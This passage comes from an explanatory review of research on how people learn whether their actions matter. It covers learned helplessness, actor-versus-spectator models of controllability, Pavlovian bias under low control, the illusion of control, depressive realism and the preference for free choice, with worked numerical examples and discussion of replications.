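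Granwald and colleagues compared a model that gave each person one prior for both games with a model that gave each person a separate prior for each game. They estimated that the single-prior model described behaviour better for 58% of participants in the first block of trials and 69% in the second. The average chance of success that people expected was also fairly stable over time. Among 101 participants who returned about two weeks later, the agreement between sessions was about 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

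The link to mood was much weaker. People with more optimistic priors reported slightly more positive feelings in the first block (r = 0.12) and at the follow-up (r = 0.23), but not in the second block. The first-block correlation fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers removed three inattentive participants. They found no link between optimistic priors and trait anxiety.

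These results support the assumption that expectations about acting spread between situations, at least when the situations are similar. The two games had different stories, and one was about keeping gains while the other was about limiting losses, but the underlying choice was the same. They were more alike than inescapable noise and anagrams are. The study also measured the priors people arrived with and did not try to make anyone helpless. Ligneul and colleagues exposed people to uncontrollable shocks and found that they relied less on their own actions when predicting events in a later task.

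### When thinking costs more than it brings

People may also become passive because working out what to do takes effort. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, propose that the brain weighs the benefit of deliberate action against its cost, and otherwise falls back on a habit or reflex. They summarise the trade-off with a rough rule:

Net benefit of deliberation ≈ controllability − average reward

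Controllability here means how much more reward the best action brings than a random one. The average reward is what the agent would usually get in the time it spends thinking, so it gives up that amount when it stops to think.

On the day when blue tokens are worth $4 and red tokens nothing, choosing carefully in room H earns $1.40 more per play than picking at random. In room Z it earns nothing extra. If the gambler could earn $1 elsewhere in the time it takes to choose carefully, deliberating is worthwhile only in room H. If they could earn $2, it isn't worthwhile in either room. An agent that has learned to expect rooms like Z will stop deliberating, and Boureau and colleagues suggest that learned helplessness may partly be a habit of not deliberating.

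This account is partly compatible with the Bayesian one, because the agent still needs a belief about controllability before it can judge whether effort is worthwhile. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) combines the two. In its model, mental effort is worth more when an agent believes it has more control. The model reproduces the tendency of depressed people to leave good options and stay with bad ones, and predicts that helplessness is related to how long people take to decide.

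The cost-benefit account predicts that people fall back on a default when control is low, so they should become more active where the default is to act, which "low control makes people passive" does not predict. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* reports an experiment on such a case, in which people chose between responding and holding back. Pavlovian responses are automatic reactions to cues, such as moving towards something that signals a reward. When people had little control over rewards, their automatic tendency to respond became stronger. The paper gives a Bayesian explanation, without assuming that people avoid effort. When control is low, a simple prediction based on the cue can work better than a more flexible one that also requires learning what each action does. On either explanation, whether losing control makes an animal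 freeze or act depends on its default.

### Low control or rare rewards?

Losing control usually means losing rewards as well, so an agent may give up because trying has seldom been rewarded. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, distinguish three reasons for not exploring: the environment is uncontrollable, the average payoff from exploring is low, or rewards for exploring are rare. In their experiment, how often rewards came affected exploration more than whether people's actions produced them. Yoking doesn't fully remove this problem, because the yoked dog's shocks end as often as its partner's, but its own attempts to end them never succeed.

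Hew and Bramley (2026), in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, found the opposite pattern. Their 93 participants tried to keep one slider on a screen within a target zone by moving either of two others. They lost a point for each move and earned five for each moment in the zone. During training, the sliders had steady effects for half of the participants and weak, erratic effects for the rest. Some in each group had a wide target zone and others a narrow one. In the test rounds, everyone had good control. People who had trained with little control made about 4.6 fewer moves on average, and the width of the target zone made no detectable difference.

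This is evidence that a history of low control can reduce action even after control returns, but it doesn't rule out rare rewards as the cause. Participants with erratic sliders probably earned less for each move during training, even when the target zone was wide. Their sliders also had more random drift, which made the task less predictable as well as less controllable. The target zone stayed the same size from training to test, so the experiment did not test what happens when rare rewards become common.

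The findings are also awkward for the idea that helplessness works through a belief people can report. Participants who had trained with more control did rate the task as more controllable, but their ratings did not improve the prediction of how often they would act once the researchers knew which training they had received. Nor did their success at identifying which slider affected which. The ratings may have been too crude to detect the belief, or the prior that guides action may not be one that people can put into words. (How accurate such judgements are, and whether depressed people make better ones, is a separate dispute.)

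All these explanations predict that an animal or person will do less after a spell without control, so observing this is weak support for any one of them. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets a stricter standard for treating a state produced in a laboratory as a model of a human disorder, which is that the result should match one theory of the disorder and not its rivals. The prefrontal experiments in rats come closest to meeting this standard. If passivity comes from learning that actions don't matter, activating a prefrontal region during inescapable shocks should prevent passivity only if it also interferes with that learning. But if passivity is the default and the region normally switches it off, activating the region should prevent it. Nobody has run an equally direct test in people.

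## How do people keep track of whether their actions matter?

Someone who expects little control needs a way to find out if that expectation is wrong. An outcome can tend to follow an action that doesn't cause it. Ligneul and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whose statements correlate with rain only because both depend on earlier weather. Transfer entropy avoids mistaking this correlation for control because it measures only how much knowing the action improves a prediction based on the present state.

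Ligneul and colleagues propose that people estimate whether their actions matter by keeping two sets of predictions. An "actor" model predicts the next state from the present state and the action, while a "spectator" model predicts it from the present state alone.

### The actor and the spectator

In their experiments the states are three shapes (a square, a circle and a triangle) and the actions are colours. Each model starts by giving every shape a probability of 1/3. After each trial, both models update their probabilities:

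Shape that appeared: new p = p + k(1 − p)

Other shapes: new p = p(1 − k)

The learning rate k, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest trial gets. The actor model has separate probabilities for each pairing of shape and colour, and the spectator model has one set for each shape. A running estimate of control, Ω, then moves towards the difference between the probabilities that the two models had given to what happened:

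new Ω = Ω + k′(actor's p − spectator's p − Ω)

Here k′ is a second learning rate, and Ω starts at zero.

Suppose that blue leads from the circle to the square and yellow leads from the circle to the triangle. A person alternates between the two colours. With both learning rates at 0.5, and counting only trials that start from the circle, the estimate develops like this:

| Trial | Colour | Next shape | Actor's p | Spectator's p | Ω afterwards |
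|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue | Square | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | Yellow | Triangle | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Blue | Square | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Yellow | Triangle | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5 | Blue | Square | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The first trial gives no evidence because both models predict at chance. After that, the actor model learns what each colour does, while the spectator model keeps predicting that the last shape will repeat.

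If the circle always led to the square instead, Ω would be −0.17 after the same five choices. It falls below zero because the spectator model learns from every trial, while the actor model has to learn about blue and yellow separately. With more trials both models would predict the square, and Ω would return to about zero.

The last step converts Ω into a weight, ω, between 0 and 1:

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Ω − threshold)))

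The person's prediction is ω times the actor model's probability plus (1 − ω) times the spectator model's. The threshold sets how much evidence the person needs before relying mainly on the actor model, and β sets how sharply the person switches between the two models. With a threshold of 0.1 and a β of 10, ω is 0.95 when Ω is 0.40 and 0.06 when Ω is −0.17.

### Looking for control without rewards

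Ligneul and colleagues tested this account with an "explore-and-predict" task. Participants chose colours freely for six or seven trials, then predicted which shape would follow each of two colours from the same starting shape. The researchers took different answers as a sign that participants believed they had control. The hidden rule changed without warning. Under two of the rules, the next shape depended on the chosen colour, and under the other two it depended on the current shape. Both kinds of rule were equally unreliable, so that control varied independently of uncertainty. No shape or colour carried a reward, and participants were paid by the hour.

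Fifty people did the task in a behavioural experiment, 32 did it in a brain scanner, and 54 did it after receiving electric shocks. In the first group, the full model correctly predicted 72.1% of people's judgements about control, compared with 66.5% for the actor model alone. The gap is modest partly because an actor model can also represent an uncontrollable rule, by learning that every colour leads to the same shape. However, it adjusts more slowly when the rule changes.

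Two other rival models are more informative because they also estimated control, but from the actor's probabilities alone. One used how uncertain those probabilities were, and the other used how much they differed between colours, which is close to instrumental divergence. Both tracked people's changing judgements less well than the full model did. Response times also fitted the account. People slowed down after events that were surprising under either model, and each kind of surprise had a separate effect.

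Only one of the task's four rules, a controllable one, allowed a shape to appear twice in a row, so a repeat revealed that participants had control. Under that rule, participants judged 82% of the time that they had control, compared with 76% under the other controllable rule, so they weren't relying on the general comparison alone.

In the shock experiment, half of the participants could learn which of six keys prevented a mild shock. The rest received the same shocks whatever they pressed. In the later task, without shocks, the second group had a higher threshold. In the example above, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.35 would lower the weight on the actor model from 0.95 to 0.61 given the same evidence. The two groups predicted about equally well, so the shocks hadn't simply made people careless. But there was no group without shocks, so it is unclear whether lacking control raised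 the threshold or having control lowered it.

Stress may also affect learning by making people expect more change. In *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023) studied 427 people during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who reported more uncontrollable stress more often abandoned a correct choice after an unlucky result, as if they expected the best option to have changed. Anxiety accounted for the link. The study surveyed existing stress, so it can't show that stress was the cause, but it suggests that some people who seem to doubt their control may instead doubt that anything stays the same for long.

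### When it pays to ignore one's own actions

The spectator model's head start in the uncontrollable case is an example of a general statistical trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error a predictor makes because it is too simple to capture what is going on. Variance is the error it makes because it fits chance patterns in a small sample. A more flexible predictor has less bias but more variance.

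Hayley Dorfman and Samuel Gershman apply this idea to rewards in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*. Their Pavlovian predictor learns how often each cue comes with a reward. Their instrumental predictor learns this separately for each action. Suppose a person has seen a cue several times, pressing a button on half of the trials and holding back on the rest. If each predictor simply averages past results, its expected squared error is:

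| Chance of reward: press / hold back | Trials of each | Cue only | Cue and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 4 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 55% / 45% | 4 | 0.033 | 0.062 |
| 75% / 25% | 4 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| 55% / 45% | 400 | 0.0028 | 0.0006 |

In the second row, the person has some control but would still predict better by ignoring it. The action-based predictor does better only if control is strong or data is plentiful.

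Dorfman and Gershman propose that people weight a cue-only (Pavlovian) predictor and an action-based one by how well each has predicted rewards. Suppose the Pavlovian predictor gave a reward a 50% chance and the action-based one gave it 75%. If the reward comes, the odds that the situation is uncontrollable fall by a third (0.50/0.75), and if it doesn't, they double (0.50/0.25). The weight on the Pavlovian predictor, w, is the resulting probability that the situation is uncontrollable.

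That weight, w, affects behaviour because a cue that predicts reward automatically encourages action. If a cue pays 75% of the time when the person holds back and 25% when they press, it pays 50% on average. The value of pressing is 0.5w + 0.25(1 − w), and the value of holding back is 0.75(1 − w). Once w exceeds 0.5, pressing has the higher value, even though the person has learned the correct odds for both actions.

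In the experiments, pressing was rewarded 75% of the time for one coloured square, and holding back was rewarded 75% of the time for another. A third square varied the overall level of control. Pressing for it was rewarded 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% in the low-control condition, where neither response was better. The researchers measured "Go bias", or how much more accurate people were on the first square than on the second. It was larger under low control in both experiments, which had 185 and 129 people. The differences were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant. The researchers excluded about three in ten participants for poor accuracy, including anyone who scored below 30% on one type of trial. That rule could remove the people with the strongest bias.

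A general habit of pressing can't explain the result, because pressing was rewarded more often under high control and should have become more habitual there. A difference in learning speed is harder to rule out. Dorfman and Gershman cite work by Swart and colleagues showing that people learn faster from a reward for acting than from a reward for holding back. This difference would produce some Go bias without any Pavlovian predictor, and Dorfman and Gershman's model leaves it out.

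Later evidence is mixed. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) reanalysed two older data sets and found that a weight that changes with experience explained behaviour better than a fixed one. A brain rhythm over the frontal cortex was also stronger when the model's estimate of control was higher. But neither data set came from an experiment that varied control, so this evidence depends on the model's estimates.

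*Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* (Sedlinská, Bolte and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which outcomes were completely random in the second of three blocks. The theory predicts that Pavlovian bias should rise when people lose control, but among the 27 people who received sham brain stimulation, it fell during the random block and was still lower afterwards. The researchers suggest that people behave differently when they notice the loss of control, as these participants did. Practice could also explain the fall, since this bias usually fades with training and the study had no comparison group that kept control throughout.

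*Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making* did include such a comparison. The bias faded less in people who lost control, as the theory predicts, but this difference appeared only when the researchers estimated the bias with a learning model, not when they used a simpler index based on counting responses. Overall, low control probably strengthens automatic responses in some conditions, but the effect is small and depends on how the experimenter removes control.

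### Learning to run the right test

*Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* gives the example of a child who earns dessert at home with good manners and then eats at a friend's house. If she always behaves well there, she will never learn whether dessert depends on her manners, so she would have to misbehave now and then.

In that study, Hillary Raab and colleagues gave 90 people aged 8 to 25 a child-friendly version of Ligneul's task. Participants chose coloured planes that flew between three islands, and had to work out which of two pilots was flying. One pilot's destination depended on the plane's colour, while the other pilot followed a fixed route. On each trial participants chose between two planes, but only one could help them identify the pilot, because the other led to the same island with either pilot.

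Even the youngest participants did well above chance, and accuracy rose with age. Children chose the informative plane at about chance level, while adults chose it more as the task went on. Accuracy improved with age mainly among people who often made informative choices. Working memory explained part of the improvement, although the study compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone as they grew up.

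Most participants, including most children, seemed to compare two sets of rules they already knew. The model that learned both sets of probabilities from experience, as in the worked example, best described only two of the 90 participants. This counts only partly against Ligneul's account, because Raab and colleagues had taught everyone the rules beforehand, and the better model still compares an actor's predictions with a spectator's. But it means people don't always build up their estimate of control slowly from experience. Simulations also showed that random exploration works better for someone who doesn't use the rules, so the children's apparently careless choices may have suited the way they were learning.

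People also get better with age at using their beliefs about who caused an outcome. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) found this in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning strengthens with age*, where participants learned about rewards while hidden agents sometimes interfered with the results. However, in *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning*, Raab and Hartley (2020) found that automatic responding was weaker in adolescents than in children or adults. If automatic responding depended only on how well people detect control, it should decline steadily with age.

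Adults sometimes go as far as failing on purpose. Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025), in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, had 67 people play simple games with a fictional partner. Each round gave a single score:

Score = c × own performance + (1 − c) × partner's performance

Here c is the player's share of control. Suppose a player knows that their own performance is 80 and sees a score of 50. They might have half the control and a partner who performs at 20, or a quarter of the control and a partner who performs at 40. If the player deliberately performs at zero, the score will be 10 in the first case and 30 in the second. Participants used this strategy mostly when they were uncertain, and it made their later judgements more accurate. They earned a bonus for accurate judgements, so a low score hurt them less than it would in most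 real collaborations.

### Paying for control

Solomyak and colleagues used a treasure-hunt game with 514 participants to test whether people also learn how much their control depends on what they spend. Players bought one, two or three tickets, for 40, 60 or 80 coins, to try to board a vehicle to a treasure worth 150 coins. If they failed to board, they walked to the nearest place, which had the treasure 20% of the time. Boarding was therefore worth an extra 120 coins on average, so paying 40 coins more for three tickets instead of one made sense only if it raised the chance of boarding by more than about 33 percentage points.

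On some planets one ticket was usually enough, on others players needed three, and on the rest even three rarely helped. The best model separately estimated how much control was available and how much it depended on extra tickets. Under this model, a player who fails with one ticket should buy more, but one who fails with three should give up. A simpler model that learned about each number of tickets separately predicted that players would keep buying on 63% of trips to the low-control planets. They bought on 47%, close to the better model's prediction of 49%.

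These players paid for control, but that doesn't mean they valued it for itself. In *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, people were more willing to work for rewards in controllable blocks than in uncontrollable ones, but so would someone who cared only about the rewards. Even the people in Ligneul's task, who had no rewards to pursue, tracked control because the researchers had asked them to make accurate predictions.

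Solomyak and colleagues defined control in terms of reward partly because they thought people were unlikely to pay for control that brings no extra reward. Their game couldn't test this assumption, because boarding the right vehicle always improved the chance of finding the treasure. A test would have to offer people more control while keeping their expected reward the same.

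## How accurate are people's judgements of their own control?

How much people will give up for control depends on how much control they think they will get. If they often believe they have control when they don't, some of their apparent preference for it may come from that false belief.

Psychologists usually study such judgements with a button and a light. On each trial, the participant presses the button or leaves it alone, and the light then comes on or stays off. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes an early version with 40 trials, after which participants judged how strongly the light depended on the button. The right answer is ΔP, the chance of the light after a press minus its chance without one. Here is a session for an imaginary participant who presses often:

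| | Light on | Light off | Chance of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed (32 trials) | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| Did not press (8 trials) | 6 | 2 | 75% |

The light is equally likely either way, so ΔP is zero and the participant has no control.

People often judge their control accurately. According to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, their ratings follow even quite subtle changes in ΔP. But when ΔP is zero, they tend to give higher ratings the more often the light comes on, which is called the outcome-density effect. Matute and colleagues, in *Illusions of causality*, report that this effect appears systematically when experimenters compare outcomes that occur 75% of the time with ones that occur 25% of the time.

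### Why a frequent light looks like control

One explanation is that people judge control mainly by coincidences, the times the light happens to come on after a press. They would then overrate their control when the light is frequent and they press a lot. In the session above, the light followed a press 24 times. If it had come on in only a quarter of the trials, it would have followed a press 8 times. Someone who pressed on 8 trials and held back on 32 would have seen only 6 coincidences, even with the light on 75% of the time. Matute and colleagues apply this to back pain, which often clears up by itself, so people who treat it with an ineffective remedy will see many recoveries after treatment.

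People may also lack the evidence they need. Someone who wants the light on has a reason to press every time, and so never sees what happens without a press. If they press on all 40 trials and the light comes on in 30, ΔP could be anything from −0.25 to 0.75. They will estimate 0.25 if they assume that the light would have come on half the time anyway, and 0.75 if they assume that it would never have come on without them. If pressing actually has no effect, both estimates are too high because of the sample and the assumption, even though the person has counted correctly.

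The pauses between trials matter too. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* points out that during a pause nobody presses and the light never comes on. Suppose the participant in the table treats 24 pauses as extra trials without a press. The light then came on in 6 of 32 such trials, or 19%, and ΔP rises from 0 to 0.56. On this reading, people who report some control are answering correctly, but about a different set of events from the one the experimenter has in mind. (The button doesn't work during a pause, so a pause is a poor test of what happens when one decides not to press.)

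All three explanations concern evidence, whereas an older one is that people overrate their control to protect their self-esteem. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* gives reasons to doubt that this is the main cause. People show similar illusions even when their self-esteem is not at risk, such as when somebody else rolls the dice for them or when they hear that someone took a fake medicine and felt better.

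### Does choosing a lottery ticket make people overconfident?

The phrase "illusion of control" comes from experiments on games of chance. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) used it to mean overestimating one's chance of success. She predicted that features of skilled activities, such as choice, competition and familiarity, would make people overconfident even when skill was irrelevant. In one study, participants cut cards against either a confident or a nervous opponent.

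Ellen Langer's best-known study was a lottery with $1 tickets that showed football players. Twenty-seven office workers picked their own tickets, and the experimenter gave 26 others matching tickets (Clark and Wohl, 2021). The choosers were later twice as likely to refuse to sell their tickets, according to Monson, James and Newall. Another lottery had 26 tickets, marked with either letters or unfamiliar symbols. Anyone could work out that the chance of winning was 1 in 26, as Chodzynska (2020) notes, but people were more reluctant to exchange a ticket if they had chosen it.

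Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) object that people may keep a ticket without thinking it more likely to win. They may like the player on it, or fear they would regret giving it up if it won. The effect of choice is also hard to reproduce. Kühberger and colleagues had tried and failed four times by 1995 (*the illusion of the illusion of control*, blog post, 2015).

Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, stating in advance how they would analyse the results. In the first seven, people who chose their own lottery numbers or colours were no more confident than people who received them at random, and bet no more money. The measures were sensitive enough to detect a real benefit of choosing. When the chances of winning ranged from 10% to 60% across six numbers, so that choosing helped, choosers bet an average of 25 cents out of 50 and non-choosers bet 20.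 When each number had a 35% chance, both groups bet an average of 18 cents.

Four later experiments found a small difference between choosers and non-choosers. With three boxes, one of which contained a dollar, choosers put their own chance of winning at 35.6% on average, and non-choosers at 32.1%. The difference came from beliefs people held before they had a box, not from choosing itself. In two final experiments, the researchers told participants that all the boxes were equally likely to win, then asked some of them for the odds before anyone had a box. Of those asked, 33% in one experiment and 26% in the other gave unequal odds. Someone who believes that the middle box is lucky will choose it, but will receive it only a third of the time if a computer assigns the boxes. So choosers end up with the box they already believed in more often than non-choosers do.

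These results weaken the explanation that people prefer free choice because choosing inflates their sense of their chances. But people who already think their favourite option has a better chance would still have a reason to choose, even if they don't value control for its own sake. Before the boxes were assigned, participants gave their favourite box an average chance of 38% to 40%, compared with 33% for a random box. The experiments also provide little evidence about the outcome-density effect, because participants judged lotteries from a description rather than from a long run of results.

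### Too high when control is low, too low when it is high

Even someone with a fair sample and no superstitions will misjudge their control if the sample is small. A Bayesian estimate lies between the prior and the evidence, so it is pulled up when control is low and down when control is high. Suppose a person clicks a mouse 20 times, and some of the clicks change the colour of the screen. The colour never changes otherwise, so the share of clicks that work is also the amount of control. The person's prior is equivalent to ten earlier clicks, of which half worked:

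Estimated control = (5 + number of clicks that worked) / 30

If 3 of the 20 clicks work, the estimate is 8/30, or 27%, although the true figure is 15%. The last column of this table gives the estimates of a pessimist whose prior is equivalent to two successes in ten clicks.

| Actual control | Estimate with a 50% prior | Estimate with a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 7% |
| 15% | 27% | 17% |
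| 85% | 73% | 63% |
| 100% | 83% | 73% |

These errors are consistent with good reasoning. If the prior fits the situations the person usually meets, the estimates will on average be closer to the truth than the raw percentages.

Gino, Sharek and Moore found this pattern in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (2011). They argue that people estimate their control imperfectly, and seemed to overestimate it in general only because earlier experiments gave them little control. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a version with mouse clicks and a coloured screen. Participants overestimated their control when clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time and underestimated it when clicks worked 85% of the time. They were accurate at 100%, where the formula gives 83%. A prior that reserved some belief for perfect control would explain this accuracy, but it is less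 obvious why people with no control weren't equally sure that they had none.

Part of the error at zero arises because, as Collins notes, nobody can believe that they have less than no control. Suppose that half of a group err upwards by 20 percentage points and the other half err downwards by 20. When actual control is zero, the first half will answer 20% and the second half will have to answer 0%, so the average is 10% even though the errors are equal in both directions. When actual control is 15%, the two halves will answer 35% and 0%, so the average is 17.5%, only 2.5 points too high. Random error combined with a floor at zero therefore explains overestimates near zero better than overestimates further up the scale. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* reports that the form of the question also contributes.

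One complication is that Gino handled all the data files and Moore never had access to the raw data, according to Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, a page where Gino's collaborators record who handled the paper's data. Moore also reports that a preregistered direct replication of the second study largely agreed with the original. A dissertation by Cobbs found the same two errors across several tasks, so the pattern does not depend on the 2011 data. Cobbs attributed the errors to people judging control by how often the light came on, which is the outcome-density effect.

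### Are depressed people more realistic?

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson used the button and light to test whether depressed people underestimate their control, as the theory of learned helplessness predicted. They sorted students by their reported symptoms and ran four experiments. In one, the light came on either 25% or 75% of the time, whatever the students did.

The depressed students rated their control accurately in all four experiments. Students without depression overestimated their control when an uncontrollable outcome was frequent or desirable, and underestimated it when they could control an outcome they did not want. This pattern became known as depressive realism, or "sadder but wiser".

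Several of the explanations for misjudged control could account for this result even if depressed people have no special insight. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, argue that depressed people press less, so they see fewer coincidences between pressing and the light. The pauses between trials may also contribute. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* cites experiments in which the effect appeared only when pauses were long and the light was frequent. On that account, depressed people, rather than non-depressed people, ignored part of the evidence.

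A pessimistic prior would also look like realism in an experiment where people have little control. In the table of mouse clicks, the pessimist is closer to the truth when control is low but further from it when control is high. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) reports roughly this pattern in psychiatric patients with major depression, who underestimated their control when they had some and were less likely than others to overestimate it when they had none. However, the second result arose largely because the patients thought the desired outcome had happened less often, which suggests that they differed in what they noticed or remembered as well as in their prior.

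Depressed people are at best slightly more realistic than others. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* notes that a 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found little overall difference, and that the result depended on the methods. The meta-analysis covered 7,305 people and put the effect at 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups were too optimistic, by 0.14 standard deviations for depressed people and 0.29 for the rest. The effect was smaller in studies with an objective standard of accuracy (0.03) than in studies without one (0.15), which is a problem for the theory that depressed people see reality more clearly.

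Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues then tried to replicate the original finding in 2022, again with a plan registered in advance. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* reports that 246 online workers and 134 students completed 40 rounds each. Two groups had no control over the light, which came on a quarter of the time for one group and three quarters of the time for the other. A third group had some control. People with more depressive symptoms did not judge their control more accurately in either sample. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control more, which is the opposite of the original finding. The researchers suspect that anxiety may explain this.

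In an interview with Jordan News, Alloy replied that the study was not a direct replication. It repeated only the second of the four original experiments, whose results she considers the least robust. It measured depression before the day of the task, so participants' moods may have changed, and it asked them about the light throughout the task instead of at the end. She also said that people without depression had shown no illusion of control, which made the result hard to interpret.

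That last point is the most serious, because if nobody overestimates their control, the study can't show whether depression removes that error. But Alloy also says that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions, and that it "simply isn't true" that depressed people see the world more accurately in general. Both sides therefore reject the popular version, but they still disagree about whether a narrower effect exists when outcomes are frequent and people without depression clearly overestimate their control. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* offers some evidence against even this narrower effect. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder had more depressive symptoms than the comparison group, but frequent rewards raised both groups' ratings by about the same amount.

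### Credit and blame

Judging control is harder when success also depends on effort or skill, because a failure then has more than one possible cause. Suppose someone succeeds on five of ten attempts. If they blame three of the failures on bad luck and exclude them, they will count five successes in seven attempts and estimate their success rate at 71%. Someone who does this in every task will overestimate their control in general.

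Early luck can have a similar effect. In a version of an experiment by Langer and Roth, people who won more often near the start of a chance sequence rated their ability to predict it more highly. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful online replication that found a smaller effect than expected, and another with mixed results.

Mancinelli and colleagues studied what people learn from success and failure when they steer a vehicle themselves. On most trials, the 35 participants chose between a nearer goal and a farther one that paid more. They had 14 seconds to reach a goal and lost 15 pence if they failed. In half the blocks, faster key presses moved the vehicle faster. In the rest, a low speed limit made extra effort useless, and people reached the farther goal on only 3% of attempts. After the task, participants completed a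 questionnaire about whether they, chance or powerful people controlled their lives.

Mancinelli and colleagues modelled each person's belief about whether a vehicle could reach the better-paid goal as a number H between −1 and 1. After a failure, H moves towards −1:

new H = H + ε(−1 − H)

Here ε is the learning rate for failure, and success at the farther goal has a separate learning rate. Starting from zero, two failures bring H to −0.19 if ε is 0.1, and to −0.64 if ε is 0.4. People who believed more strongly that they controlled their own lives had higher learning rates for failure. They also attempted the farther goal less often, with correlations of −0.50 when effort helped and −0.55 when it didn't.

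People who believed in their own control gave up the harder goal sooner and switched to the one they could reach, though one might have expected them to persist. A general belief in one's own control therefore doesn't require overrating it in every task, and may even depend on taking failures seriously. But the sample was small, and nobody asked participants what they blamed for each failure, so the model describes how they reacted to failures but not how they explained them. When effort was useless, the model also couldn't reliably distinguish fast learning from low initial expectations. Older experiments by Julian Rotter's group had found nearly the reverse. When the experimenters described a task as one of skill, people raised their expectations quickly after a success and lowered them slowly after failures.

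### What a mistaken belief in control costs

Someone who overestimates their control will sometimes pay for actions that have no effect. Suppose a person earns $1 each time the light comes on, and pressing costs 10 cents. They believe that pressing raises the chance of the light from 25% to 75%, but the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not they press. They press on all 40 trials and waste $4.

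Now suppose pressing does raise the chance from 25% to 75%, but the person thinks it useless and never presses. Each press would have earned 50 cents on average and cost 10 cents, so they lose $16. With these numbers, missing real control costs four times as much as paying for imaginary control, so overestimating control is the safer error. Pressing is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that it works. If each press costs 40 cents instead, missing real control loses $4 and paying for imaginary control loses $16, and pressing is worthwhile only if the chance that it works is above 80%.

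The insurance doesn't strictly require an overestimate. A person who correctly puts the chance at 25% should press at 10 cents even though it probably does nothing. Overestimates help only if people can't hold or use such a belief accurately. Gossner and Steiner (2018) study agents who cannot avoid misperceiving what their actions will bring but have some influence over which errors they make. The errors that reduce their payoffs least are systematic and can include an illusion of control.

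Overestimating their control seems to help people persist. In two experiments in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, the researchers made people feel more in control of a light bulb by having it light up more often. The more control people felt, the longer they later persisted as the rewards for continuing shrank. This persistence is useful when a bad spell will pass but wasteful when it won't. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* found that problem gamblers are more prone to the illusion than other people in the standard task, although this doesn't establish that the illusion made them gamble.

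People who press a cheap button just in case it works can also end up pressing it indefinitely, because someone who presses every time never finds out that pressing is useless. At 10 cents a press, not pressing for ten trials costs $4 if the button works and saves $1 if it doesn't. Testing the button this way is a poor bargain with only 20 trials left, but it is worthwhile for someone who expects to press thousands of times and thinks it reasonably likely that the button does nothing.

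## Why do people prefer to choose for themselves when choosing gains them nothing?

Picking their own lottery ticket makes people little or no more confident of winning, so those who like to choose probably have some other reason. Experimenters measure this preference with a two-stage task that became popular through work on rats. A person first picks either a free branch or a forced branch, each of which leads to a pair of pictures. On the free branch the person chooses between the pictures, while on the forced branch they must select the one the computer marks. The selected picture then brings a reward or nothing. If the better free picture is rewarded as often as the marked one, someone who wants only rewards has no reason to prefer the free branch.

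Munuera and colleagues ran three experiments with this task. Participants first practised on both branches equally often to learn what each picture paid. In the first experiment, with 58 people, the better free picture always paid as often as the forced one. In the second, with 36 people, the forced picture paid more in some blocks.

| Experiment | Forced picture pays | Free pictures pay | People took the free branch |
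|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% and 50% | 65% of the time |
| First | 75% | 75% and 25% | 62% |
| First | 100% | 100% and 0% | 66% |
| Second | 75% | 75% and 25% | 68% |
| Second | 85% | 75% and 25% | 49% |
| Second | 95% | 75% and 25% | 39% |

The preference appeared as soon as the test began and did not fade, which counts against curiosity as the main motive. When rewards were certain, people even did slightly worse by choosing. They earned a reward on every forced trial but on only 98.9% of free trials, where they sometimes selected the picture that never gave one.

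Munuera and colleagues estimated from the second experiment that the average person would be indifferent between the branches if the forced picture gave a reward 88% of the time. The average person therefore valued choosing as much as about 13 extra rewards per 100 trials. Even when the forced picture gave a reward 95% of the time, 32 of the 36 participants still took the free branch occasionally.

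These rewards were green euro signs on a screen, and none of them had a fixed cash value. Everyone received €40, although the researchers had told them that €10 of it depended on doing all the trials correctly. Giving up a green euro sign is easier than giving up a euro, so the price of 13 rewards may overstate what people would pay. (*The intrinsic value of choice* is better evidence on that point, since people there lost real money by keeping decisions for themselves.)

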